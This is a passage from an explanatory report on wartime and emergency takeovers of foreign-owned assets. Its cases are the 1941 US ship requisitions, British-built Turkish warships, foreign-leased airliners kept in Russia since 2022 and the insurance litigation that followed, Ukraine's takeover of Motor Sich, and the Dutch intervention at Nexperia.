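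Under the act, the United States could only buy or charter a ship that a foreign government had owned and used exclusively for sovereign purposes since 3 September 1939. Any commercial use since then created a presumption against this exemption. If the foreign government owed the United States money, Washington could withhold the price and apply it to the debt. The exemption was narrow in practice. According to a press report preserved as TimeGhost's *U.S. takes 13 French ships into custody* (1941), foreign governments owned only one or two of the more than a hundred idle ships. The same report states that the Senate voted 43 to 38 against a ban on transferring one belligerent's ships to another.

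By 28 June, three weeks after the act, the Maritime Commission had assigned eight of the Danish ships to the Army and private operators, according to The Pittsburgh Press' *Seized ships given to Army, U.S. firms* (1941). Seven more followed in early July, and Britain agreed to waive its rights over the Danish ships, according to Papers Past's *Danish Vessels*. The Americans had needed entirely new crews for the Dutch ships in 1918, but not for the Danish ones, because the act let the president relax the usual rules so that foreigners could serve. In *U.S, Maritime Commission Appeal to Danish Seamen*, the commission asked the men to stay on. They had been stuck aboard since the invasion, subject to American immigration restrictions and reportedly under pressure from the government in occupied Denmark. The commission renamed the ships and removed their nationality and home ports.

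The owners waited until after the war for a settlement. In *The Danish Minister (Kauffmann) to the Assistant Secretary of State (Clayton)*, Kauffmann (1945) wrote with relief that the Americans had accepted 1941 international sales as the basis for compensation. He wanted a lump-sum settlement through diplomatic channels. The U.S. State Department (1946) had insisted that the owners first try the remedies under the 1941 act. In January 1946 it reported that a settlement was close. The United States would pay for title and for use, and would return the surviving ships to the owners who wanted them.

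### Turkey's warships, 1939

Winston Churchill, who had taken the Ottoman dreadnoughts in 1914, returned to the Admiralty on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war on Germany. Two days later Britain bought six destroyers that British yards were building for Brazil. *HMS Havant (H 32)* says that one of them was requisitioned a day earlier, but other accounts describe a purchase.

The Brazilian ships resembled the Royal Navy's own H-class destroyers, so Britain could use them with few changes. The naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island notes that each carried three guns instead of the planned four to make room for more depth charges, the explosives destroyers drop on submarines. The first ship entered service in December 1939 and the last in June 1940. Havant had served for less than six months when German aircraft crippled her off Dunkirk.

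Turkey had four submarines and four destroyers on order, financed partly through an agreement that let it order warships in Britain on credit (Hansard, 1938). By July 1939, officials had approved contracts worth almost £5 million under a £6 million arms credit but had advanced only £472,310 (Hansard, 1939). Turkey therefore probably had much less of its own money at stake than the Ottomans had in 1914.

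When war broke out, the Royal Navy requisitioned four submarines that Vickers was building for Turkey at Barrow. But Britain also wanted Turkey's help, and on 19 October 1939 it signed a treaty of mutual assistance with Turkey and France. A minister explained that the treaty required Britain and France to give Turkey all the aid in their power if a European state attacked it (Hansard, 1940). Keeping the submarines permanently would have harmed the new alliance.

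In 1941 Britain asked Turkey to send crews to collect the ships. The British embassy issued the crews' visas on 14 June, according to *Büyük Güçlerin Mücadelesinde Akdeniz* (Küçük, 2017), which uses British and Turkish archives. Turkey and Germany signed their pact four days later, on 18 June. *The Refah Tragedy during the WWII and Developments in the Aftermath* (Yalçın and Şahin) presents Britain's request as a reaction to Turkey's friendship with Germany. The pact may have made Britain more eager, but it does not explain the request by itself.

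The crews never arrived. They sailed from Mersin for Egypt on 23 June in the Refah, an old freighter that had two lifeboats and room for 28 people but was carrying about 200. An unidentified submarine torpedoed her that night, and 168 people died. Germany claimed that Britain had sunk the Refah to avoid handing over the warships. British officers privately suspected a French submarine, but their ambassador did not tell the Turks. The British embassy in Ankara wanted the deliveries to go ahead, the navy preferred to delay them, and some British politicians objected to delivering the warships at all.

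In July British officials nevertheless planned to deliver all eight vessels by the end of September. The table lists those dates, from Küçük, and what happened to the ships.

| Vessel | Type | Planned handover, 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultanhisar | Destroyer | 5 July | Delivered during the war |
| Demirhisar | Destroyer | 10 September | Delivered during the war |
| Muavenet | Destroyer | End of August | Became HMS Inconstant; returned after the war |
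| Gayret | Destroyer | End of September | Became HMS Ithuriel; German aircraft badly damaged her |
| Oruç Reis | Submarine | Early August | Delivered in May 1942 |
| Murat Reis | Submarine | End of August | Delivered in May 1942 |
| Burak Reis | Submarine | Early September | Served as P614; returned after the war |
| Uluç Ali Reis | Submarine | End of September | Served as P615; a German submarine sank her in 1943 |

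The navy's reluctance contributed to the delay, but the submarines were also unfinished. According to Navypedia, Vickers finished the first in December 1941 and the last in April 1942, so the July timetable was never realistic for them. Some accounts say Britain took over the destroyers Muavenet and Gayret at the start of the war, but *HMS Ithuriel (H 05)* (Mason, 2005) dates the formal acquisition to 14 November 1941. The later date fits better, since officials were still planning in July to give both ships to Turkey.

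Britain delivered the two submarines in 1942 to strengthen Turkey against Germany, according to *Turkish Class*, a British submarine history page. Turkey was still neutral, and a Barrow submarine history on DiscMaster records that the boats sailed under orders to attack only in self-defense. Britain gave up these modern submarines while it needed them for the war, but it kept and used the other two. After the war it returned the surviving submarine and destroyer, and in 1946 it gave Turkey another destroyer, also named Gayret, to replace the original.

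The Ottomans had received neither ships nor payment after 1914. This time Turkey got most of its vessels, though some came years late. Küçük finds no public anger comparable to that of 1914 and attributes this to Turkey's alliance with Britain. The credit terms and the promise of delivery probably also helped. The ships' effect on Turkish policy is harder to judge. Turkey's leaders had stronger reasons for caution than the four submarines, and they stayed out of the war until February 1945, when Germany was nearly beaten.

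Turkey had also ordered submarines from the Krupp yard at Kiel, and Germany treated that order less generously. Turkish sailors brought one of the boats, Saldıray, home in the summer of 1939. The German navy seized her unfinished sister, Batıray, so Oryx (2023) thinks Turkey would have lost Saldıray too if she had been delayed by a few months. Germany could not seize two more submarines of the same program, which Turkish workers were building in Istanbul under German supervision and mostly from local materials.

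## Russia keeps foreign-owned airliners, 2022 onward

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its government banned the export of aircraft. About 400 airliners owned by foreign leasing companies stayed in the country, and Russian airlines kept flying them. The airlines had already operated these jets for years with Russian crews, whereas the United States had to find a use for the Swedish fighters it took in 1940. Their main difficulty was keeping the jets flying after the manufacturers stopped supplying parts.

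### The leases and the sanctions

Airlines rent many of their aircraft. In a typical lease, the leasing company, or lessor, keeps ownership, while the airline pays rent, maintains and insures the plane, and returns it when the lease ends. Much of this business runs through Ireland, the home of AerCap, the world's largest lessor. Many of the jets in Russia were registered in Bermuda, so Bermuda's authorities certified them as fit to fly.

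Some Russian airlines depended on Western owners far more than others. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English judgment on the lessors' insurance claims, lists the airlines' fleets at about the time of the invasion. S7, the largest private airline, rented 84 of its 108 aircraft from lessors in the EU, Britain or the United States, and Ural Airlines rented 50 of its 53. State-controlled Aeroflot rented only 29 of its 183 aircraft from such lessors. Russian lessors owned 81 of the others, and lessors in other foreign countries owned 58.

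The Russian business daily Vedomosti reports 515 foreign aircraft on lease, worth about $10 billion (Brémont 2026, *avions loués en Russie, Moscou vise 2028*). Of these, 407 were still in Russia when the two sides began negotiating settlements. A Russian government program of June 2022 gave a higher figure of about 700, probably because it included aircraft from lessors in countries that had not imposed sanctions.

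The United States tightened its controls on aircraft and parts on the day of the invasion. EU sanctions that took effect on 26 February banned the supply of aircraft and parts to anyone in Russia or for use there, but let existing leases run until 28 March. On 1 March the European Commission confirmed to AerCap that leasing counted as supply. Britain issued its own ban the same day but gave existing leases no extra time.

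AerCap acted before the deadline. On 26 February it asked its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland, and it terminated most of the leases on 4 March. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE), another large lessor, was also sending termination notices that week. President Putin later complained that the lessors had no right to take the planes before the contracts ran out. The lessors argued that the airlines had already defaulted, for instance on their insurance obligations.

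Owners had the best chance of recovering a plane when it was outside Russia. AerCap recovered one from a Taiwanese maintenance shop and stopped another from leaving Turkey. It failed to hold an Azur Air jet in the Dominican Republic, and the jet flew back to Russia. Four days later it went to Egypt, and AerCap recovered it. A DAE plane rented by Nordwind, a holiday airline, flew to Mexico City on 8 March, and DAE recovered it there. Another left for Hong Kong the same day and returned to Russia. The Transport Minister, Vitaly Savelyev, first put Russia's losses abroad at 78 aircraft and later at 75.

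### Russia's measures in order

The government began by pressuring the airlines. Savelyev, who had run Aeroflot until 2020, met their representatives on 26 February. Tatiana Fileva, then chief executive of S7, recalled that everyone was confused and decided nothing. The next day the Prosecutor General warned that helping a foreign organization against Russia's security could be treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. On 2 March the federal aviation agency ordered airlines to report any demand from a lessor. Two days later its regional offices were telling them to apply to move their foreign-registered planes to the Russian register.

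On 5 March the agency recommended that airlines suspend international flights with foreign-leased aircraft, because other countries might detain the planes. These instructions had doubtful legal force. A Russian aviation channel reported that the Transport Ministry's lawyers had said the agency's telegrams had no regulatory status.

Binding rules followed within days. On 8 March, Putin signed Decree 100, which allowed the government to ban exports of listed goods, and Resolution 311 put aircraft and engines on the list from 10 March. A companion resolution required a permit for exports to Russia's partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, such as Kazakhstan. The ban exempted vehicles in international transport, so on paper an airline might still have flown a jet abroad on a normal service and left it there. The government did not exclude planes going back to lessors in "unfriendly" countries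 from that exemption until May. The ban was due to expire at the end of 2022, but the government extended it twice, to the end of 2025.

Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates for aircraft operating in Russia on 12 March. On 14 March Putin signed Law 56-FZ, which let the Russian agency issue certificates for foreign-leased planes on the Russian register. Under Resolution 411, in force from 23 March, an airline could register a plane without the owner's consent and without proof that it was off its old register. International aviation law does not allow an aircraft to be on two national registers at once. Savelyev told a parliamentary committee on 22 March that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft. That is more than the Western lessors owned, so it probably includes planes that Russian lessors had registered abroad.

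Under Resolution 412, in force from 31 March, airlines kept paying rent on their foreign leases, but in roubles, into special "S accounts" at the central bank. Savelyev maintained that owners only had to convert the money and collect it. This was close to no payment for a Western lessor, because accepting rent after 28 March would have meant continuing a lease that the EU had forbidden. The arrangement was due to expire at the end of 2026. Brémont reported in November that the Transport Ministry had drafted an extension to the end of 2028, but the government had not yet adopted it.

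When the United States stopped the export of Sweden's planes in 1940, it needed a second law to use them. Russia needed only an export ban to keep using the leased jets because its airlines already had them.

### Seizure, restraint or default

In March 2022 Savelyev told the parliamentary committee that Western workshops would keep the planes if Russia sent them for servicing, because "we took someone else's property". But in June he said on television that Russia had not expropriated anything. The government never claimed to own the planes, and it offered to buy them.

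The label decided which insurers had to pay. The lessors' war-risks insurance covered losses from a list of causes that included confiscation, seizure, restraint, detention and requisition under a government's order, and their all-risks insurance covered nearly everything else. The all-risks insurers were liable if an airline had decided on its own to keep a plane after its lease ended, and the war-risks insurers were liable if the state had kept it in Russia. Each group of insurers therefore argued that the loss had a cause the other group covered.

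AerCap sided with the war-risks insurers and argued that the airlines had chosen to keep the planes for commercial reasons. It stood to gain from this argument, because its war-risks cover was capped at $1.2 billion and its all-risks cover could have paid more. The argument was plausible for the first days of March. No law yet prevented airlines from returning planes, and a few airlines did fly planes out. Ural Airlines had a commercial reason to keep its planes, since it would have had only three aircraft left if it had returned all the Western-owned ones.

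The evidence for a state decision is stronger, and much of it comes from the Russian side. Savelyev told the committee that the government had forbidden companies to give aircraft away. In 2023 he said some airlines had been ready to hand planes over until the law stopped them. Fileva said S7 needed eight months to return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, a type Russia did not allow to fly. She also said the government decided which aircraft could leave. At a celebration of Russian aviation in February 2023, Savelyev thanked Putin for keeping the planes, and Putin replied, "It was you who kept them – I just agreed to it."

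Butcher decided the point in June 2025, after a five-month trial involving more than 50 barristers. According to the court's summary, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), he found that the owners lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, the day the export ban took effect, and that the ban caused the loss. The war-risks insurers therefore had to pay.

The same insurance policies covered both restraint and requisition, so the judge did not have to choose between them. In substance, Russia requisitioned the use of the planes, left private airlines in possession, and offered payment in a form the owners could not accept. It might have invoked the right of angary. Russia was a belligerent, most of the lessors' home countries were not at war, and aircraft fall within even the narrow definition of the right. But angary would have required Russia to pay full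 compensation, and it relied on its own decrees instead.

### Flying without the makers

A modern airliner can take off without its maker's permission, but it needs a steady supply of parts, many of which mechanics must replace after a set number of hours or flights. It also needs engine overhauls at specialized workshops, and repair instructions and software updates from the makers. Airlines normally fit only parts that an aviation authority has approved. Sanctions cut Russian airlines off from official sources of these parts and services. The planes kept flying at first because each part had some life left.

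In its June 2022 program, the Russian government forecast that at least 70 percent of the foreign fleet would remain operational until the end of 2025, and acknowledged that Russian factories could not replace the rest quickly. Foreign-made aircraft then carried about 95 percent of passengers. Putin was less certain that September, when he wondered aloud whether Russia would keep flying the leased planes for one, two or three more years.

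More than four years after the export ban, most of the fleet still flies. In *Великий почин* (2026), the Russian business daily Kommersant counted 130 idle airliners in June 2026, or 19.3 percent of the 673 at the country's eleven largest airlines, and attributed this to prolonged maintenance. Those airlines carry more than 90 percent of the country's passengers. The count uses data from Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, and similar sources, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские авиакомпании приземлили почти пятую часть парка* (2026).

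Russian airlines had 20 percent of their planes idle, according to BFM.ru's *У российских перевозчиков простаивает 20% от парка самолетов*, about double the normal high-season maximum of 10 percent. BFM.ru's experts considered this a good result for a country under sanctions.

The share of aircraft grounded varied widely between airlines. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) breaks down the same count, with 37 of the Aeroflot group's 349 aircraft on the ground, close to the normal rate, and 93 of the other airlines' 322. S7 alone had 33 of its 104 aircraft idle, mostly because of engine problems. According to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026), airlines with more of the newer Western aircraft have struggled most to get engines, parts and maintenance. The most advanced jets, which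 had been the most attractive to keep, were thus the hardest to support. CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) also attributes the groundings to a lack of Western-certified tools and technical instruments.

These figures show only indirectly how the seized planes have fared. They include aircraft that Russian companies always owned, such as the Russian-built Superjets at Aeroflot's subsidiary Rossiya, and planes that airlines have since bought from the lessors. They also omit aircraft that airlines have removed from their fleets. Comparing current fleets with those of 2022 accounts for the removed aircraft. S7 had 108 aircraft at the time of the invasion and about 71 in service in June 2026, or roughly two-thirds.

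Azur Air, a charter airline, has done much worse. It had 34 aircraft in 2022, 30 of them rented from Western lessors. By June 2026 it had nine, and the aviation agency had barred three of those from flying after inspections found abnormal engine readings, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026). Maintenance cannot explain the whole drop, because owners had recovered some of the original planes abroad and the holiday market had changed. Azur's planes had also made several unscheduled landings that year, which is a warning about safety at one airline. Accident figures for the whole country would be needed to show whether Russian flying has become more dangerous.

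The airlines must have found parts outside official channels to keep so many planes in service. They had stocks in 2022, and traders in third countries could buy parts and resell them. Mechanics can also take parts from parked planes to keep others flying. If airlines do this often, some of the 130 idle planes will be incomplete and will never return to service. Others may still return. ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 recovers two A320neo jets from lengthy storage* reports that S7 has brought back two of its newer Airbuses.

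Passenger numbers have held up better than the fleet. Russian airlines carried 111 million people in 2021 and 95 million in 2022, when Savelyev blamed much of the fall on airport closures. The Aeroflot group carried 26 million in the first half of 2026, 0.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions in June* (2026). Airlines have managed this partly by filling more seats. www1.ru's *Has the Russian aircraft fleet exhausted itself?* (2026), citing the airlines' association, puts occupancy at 89.5 percent and calls this the system's limit. The association reported that airlines were retiring foreign aircraft fast and moving planes from domestic routes to more profitable international ones.

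By October 2026 Russia had proposed that Vietnamese airlines lend it aircraft with crews and maintenance to add capacity, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). The planes would be Airbuses or Boeings, and the Vietnamese airlines would risk American or European sanctions. The headline overstates the decline, since four in five aircraft at Russia's main airlines were flying that summer, but the request suggests that the government was not confident in its fleet.

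Some of the planes also lost their use because their customers were abroad. AirBridgeCargo, once Russia's largest cargo airline, had 18 aircraft and served customers mostly in North America, Europe and Asia. It has not flown any of them since March 2022. Passenger airlines could move their jets to domestic routes, where there was plenty of demand because Russia is so large. A plane flown abroad could still be arrested over an unsettled ownership claim, and in March 2022 Savelyev said that Russia would send abroad only Russian-made planes or planes that had always been on its own register. A host that took AI hardware would also have to maintain it without its maker, though chips and airliners wear out in different ways.

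### What Russia paid

Keeping the planes was expensive for the Russian state, which gave the aviation industry 174 billion roubles in 2022, including 110 billion for passenger flights. The state tied the money for flights to the distance passengers traveled, because officials feared that airlines would otherwise take the subsidy and park the aircraft.

The state then helped airlines buy the planes from their owners. In August 2022 the Transport Ministry offered the airlines 15-year loans at 1.5 percent from the National Wealth Fund, the state's reserve. Industry sources told Kommersant that few deals would follow, because sanctions prevented Western lessors from accepting the money. By March 2023 the government had allocated about 300 billion roubles for purchases, and Aeroflot had bought ten long-haul aircraft.

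The sources were too pessimistic. The EU and other authorities later permitted some settlements, and between August and December 2023 AerCap received $1.3 billion through six agreements with Russian airlines and a Russian insurance company. DAE received $118.6 million for the planes it had leased to Aeroflot. Brémont, citing Vedomosti, reports that agreements had covered 204 of the 407 aircraft by the end of 2025.

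AerCap received its first large payments within two years, whereas the German shipowners of 1917, whose government had lost the war, waited more than a decade. Russia had a practical reason to pay, because a plane with a clear title could fly abroad with less risk of being seized. But settlement did not restore access to Western parts, so the planes that Russian airlines bought were no easier to maintain.

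### What the insurers paid, and the appeals

The lessors' insurance distinguished between "possessed" cover, for planes in the lessor's own hands, and "contingent" cover, for planes out on lease. The airline had to insure a leased plane, and the lessor's contingent cover paid if the airline's insurance did not.

Fidelis, one of the insurers, argued that the backstop could cover only what the leases had required the airlines to insure. Those policies protected an airline against losing its plane, and the Russian airlines still had their planes. The insurers also argued that AerCap was claiming protection it had not paid for. They calculated that AerCap would have paid $1,868 for a year's contingent war cover of $100 million. A separate product that insures lessors against being unable to repossess a plane would have cost about $900,000 for the same amount of cover.

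Despite the large price difference, AerCap could rely on the wording of the policy, which covered "all risks of physical loss or damage howsoever occasioned" apart from listed exclusions and had a separate section for war risks. Butcher held that the lessors could recover under the contingent cover and that EU and US sanctions did not stop insurers from paying them.

The claims concerned 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. AerCap won just over $1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026), about half of the roughly $2 billion it had sought under the all-risks cover. With earlier settlements, AerCap's total was at least $2.3 billion, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The legal directory Legal 500 converts the award to £809 million and calls it the largest a British court had ever made.

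Butcher refused the insurers permission to appeal in October 2025, but the Court of Appeal granted it on 31 March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026) sets out the four grounds of appeal. Two concern the contingent cover, including Fidelis's argument about what the leases required. A third is whether AerCap must give credit for sums connected with its Russian settlements.

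The remaining ground concerns whether the planes were lost at all. Butcher had asked whether it was more likely than not that the owners would fail to recover them. The insurers want a stricter test, under which a plane is lost only if its owner has no more than a "mere chance" of getting it back. They also want the court to judge the position as it stood in June 2022, when AerCap sued, and to consider that AerCap might sell the planes to the Russians at market value. The 2023 settlements help them on this last point, since AerCap eventually got $1.3 billion from Russia. But in March 2022 Russia's government was refusing to let the planes go, and no owner could have counted on a sale that sanctions might forbid.

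The court ordered a five-day hearing but had not set a date as of April. It does not appear to have ruled on these grounds by early December 2026. It had already refused on 10 March to hear a separate appeal over interest.

Two insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, sued other war-risks underwriters to recover around $340 million. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million, while Fidelis had paid it $240 million and another lessor, Merx, about $50 million. The two insurers argued that the other underwriters should have paid first. A London court dismissed the claims on 13 May 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). It held that Chubb and Fidelis could recover only by taking over the lessors' own rights against those underwriters.

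A second large case concerns the Russian airlines' own insurance policies. Russian insurers had passed much of the risk to reinsurers in London, and the law firm Stewarts explains that "cut-through" clauses let lessors claim from those reinsurers directly. In 2024 an English judge refused to leave the dispute to Russian courts because the lessors were very unlikely to get a fair trial there. The London court scheduled the trial for autumn 2026. According to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*, the reinsurers argue that Russian law, which governs many of the policies, does not allow the lessors to claim directly.

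## Taking control of a company: Motor Sich, 2022, and Nexperia, 2025

In November 2022 Ukraine took control of Motor Sich, an aircraft-engine maker that Chinese investors had spent years trying to take over. The state took the company's shares, and the company kept its factory, workers, drawings and supply contracts.

In September 2025, the Netherlands intervened at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, without taking its shares. The Dutch economics minister gained a veto over company decisions, and a court separately suspended the chief executive. The Netherlands was not at war, so this was not a wartime requisition, but the minister did use an emergency law on a foreign-owned technology company. Unlike Motor Sich, Nexperia had factories in several countries.

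### The blocked purchase of Motor Sich

Motor Sich, in the southeastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, makes engines for helicopters, transport planes and missiles. Russia was its main customer until Ukraine cut military trade in 2014, and the company then turned to China. Investors led by the Chinese company Beijing Skyrizon bought more than half of its shares. In 2017 a Kyiv court froze a large block of those shares at the request of Ukraine's security service, which suspected a plan to move production abroad.

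The investors also needed approval from Ukraine's competition authority, but never got it. The United States opposed the purchase because it expected the Chinese military to benefit from the engine technology. John Bolton, then the American national security adviser, raised the matter in Kyiv in August 2019. In January 2021 the United States restricted exports to Skyrizon, and Ukraine imposed its own sanctions on the company two weeks later. In March Ukraine's security council announced that Motor Sich would return to state ownership. A court froze all the shares that month and put them under a state agency that manages seized assets.

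The investors therefore had little control left to lose when Russia invaded in February 2022. They had already started arbitration under the 1992 investment treaty between China and Ukraine, and by late 2021 they were claiming about $4.5 billion. They could bring the case themselves, unlike the Norwegian shipowners of 1917, who needed their government to do it. The arbitration was still undecided when Ukraine took the shares.

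### Ukraine takes the shares

Ukraine's constitution normally requires the state to pay in full before it takes private property. Under martial law or a state of emergency, the state may take the property first and pay later. Under a 2012 law, officials record the taking and value the property, and the owner can dispute the valuation in court. If the state did not pay in advance, it must pay within five budget years after martial law ends. If the property still exists when martial law ends, the owner can sue to get it back, but must return any compensation, minus a reasonable charge for the state's use of the property.

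These rules work better for a truck, which comes back worn but recognizable, than for a company, which may have new managers, new debts and different products after several years under the defense ministry. Russian missiles had also already hit Motor Sich's factory, which was still within their range. A valuation made in November 2022 would reflect both the war damage and the earlier freeze on the shares, so the Chinese investors have good reason to argue that their real loss came before the war.

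On 5 November 2022, Ukraine's supreme military command decided to take control of Motor Sich. The state took over the shares the next day, and the government announced the decision on 7 November. The decision also covered two oil companies, a truck maker and a maker of electrical transformers, whose main owners included some of Ukraine's richest businessmen. The shares of all five companies became military property under the defense ministry. Officials said the state would either return the shares or pay for them once martial law ended.

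The government said it needed the companies to work around the clock for the army. It also had reason to distrust Motor Sich's management. Two weeks earlier the security service had arrested the company's longtime president, Vyacheslav Bohuslayev, on suspicion of supplying Russia with parts for military helicopters. Taking the shares let the state choose who ran the factory without having to find new engineers, whereas the United States had to find new crews for the Dutch ships in 1918. Wartime secrecy makes it hard to tell how much production increased.

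### The Dutch minister's order

Nexperia grew out of the chip division of Philips, the Dutch electronics company. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics manufacturer, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion (Yicai Global, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia's chips are simple and standardized, but cars need them for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026).

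Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, also controlled Wingtech, which was under American trade restrictions. American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if he stayed, according to court papers described in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted firm. Nexperia had promised the Dutch government that it would change how it was run, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) it did not do so.

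On 30 September the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. He explained his reasons to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Zhang was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group, and that there were plans to close or sharply reduce the European sites once enough had moved. He believed that without the order, Nexperia's European production would soon have disappeared. Much of his evidence was confidential, so outsiders cannot check how soon this would have happened. American pressure probably affected the timing of the order, but the danger he described may still have been real.

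The act dates from 1952, and no minister had used it before. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that Article 2 lets a minister order the holder of goods to keep them available for an emergency. The minister can, for example, forbid the holder to use them up, or require the holder to keep them in good condition or in a particular place. This wording suits stored goods such as grain or fuel, but Karremans used it to forbid Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business operations or staff for one year.

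The first official announcement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), went further, stating that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of its products. Taylor Wessing found no explanation of these powers in the act and no criteria for using them. That left the minister with wide discretion, but it also gave Wingtech, which has challenged the order in court, an obvious objection.

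Karremans rejected reports that the state had taken control of Nexperia and described its role as that of a supervisor. The order required regular production and exports to continue. His description is accurate in that a veto can stop a company from moving a machine but cannot make anyone run it. The veto also cost the state much less than buying the company would have. But for an owner who wanted to reorganize the business, losing the right to change anything for a year was much like losing control.

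### The court suspends the chief executive

The day after the order, several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. Wingtech later complained that the court made its first rulings that day without hearing Wingtech's side, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The court issued more rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October.

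The court suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. One reason was Nexperia's very large orders for silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Nexperia had placed the orders with a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake.

Yuching, the Wingtech subsidiary that held the shares, still owned them. According to *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary of its February 2026 ruling, Yuching lost only its voting majority while the case continued. It kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. Wingtech therefore still owned Nexperia but could not choose its managers, set its strategy or sell it.

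The Dutch government insisted that it had no part in these measures. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described them as a regular procedure under Dutch company law, completely separate from the order. The measures did have a separate legal basis, and the court ruled on Nexperia's interests without judging the minister's decision. But the state joined the case to explain its order, and the court counted Nexperia's broken promises to the ministry against the company. The order and the court's measures also complemented each other, since the minister could stop harmful decisions while the court replaced the man accused of making them.

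### China stops the exports

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain. It then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. The Dutch government could give orders to the head office in Nijmegen, but most of the machines it wanted to protect were in other countries.

China responded by requiring an export licence for anything Nexperia's Chinese sites sent to customers. Karremans dates this to 4 October, while Taylor Wessing gives 14 October. The minister's date is more likely, because his ministry was dealing directly with the Chinese authorities. If he is right, China acted eight days before the Dutch government announced its order.

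The licensing process was slow and unpredictable. Within weeks, Europe had a shortage of the chips whose supply the order was meant to secure. Some companies stopped production, and carmakers looked for other suppliers. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines delivered as usual but could not immediately replace the Chinese output.

An agreement between the United States and China helped settle the matter. Announced on 1 November, it allowed companies to apply for exemptions from the Chinese controls. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, and called the suspension a constructive step. Taylor Wessing suggests that he may have acted under pressure from the car industry.

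Karremans gave up less than it appeared when he suspended the order, because Zhang was still suspended and the administrator still held the shares. He told parliament that these court measures made him more confident about suspending the order. Nexperia also still had to inform him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. China could point to a Dutch concession, but Wingtech still did not control the head office.

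### One company becomes two

The Chinese plants stopped following the head office's instructions in October 2025. Later that month the head office stopped sending wafers to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, saying the plant was not paying for them. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found that the rift had severely disrupted production and put deliveries to customers at serious risk. It nevertheless kept its measures in place and ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

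By the autumn of 2026 the Chinese business was operating on its own. The head office could not get financial information from it, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders* reports that Invest International, a Dutch public finance institution, had lent Nexperia $60 million early in the year.

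Courts on each side could reach only part of the company. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court, seeking 8 billion yuan (more than $1.1 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports Wingtech's argument that the defendants had helped to enforce "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch side. In August the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) adds that the freeze covered Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, which were the basis of the head office's legal claim to the plants.

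Dutch courts had more power over the patents, because the Dutch company is the registered owner of the group's intellectual property worldwide. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit those rights. Nexperia was also suing Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese subsidiary in the Netherlands for damages it put at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

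On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber went further, ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, including its efforts to find new partners and investors. Wingtech said the penalty for breaching most of the obligations was €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The fines could still hurt Wingtech because its most valuable asset is its shareholding in a Dutch company.

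Wingtech has had limited success in Dutch courts. In June 2026 an advocate general advised the Dutch Supreme Court to reject Wingtech's appeals against the October 2025 rulings, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Advocaat-generaal*. Such advice is independent and does not bind the court. In September a court in Arnhem let Wingtech question Nexperia's directors under oath, but only about the repayment of a loan, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren* (2026).

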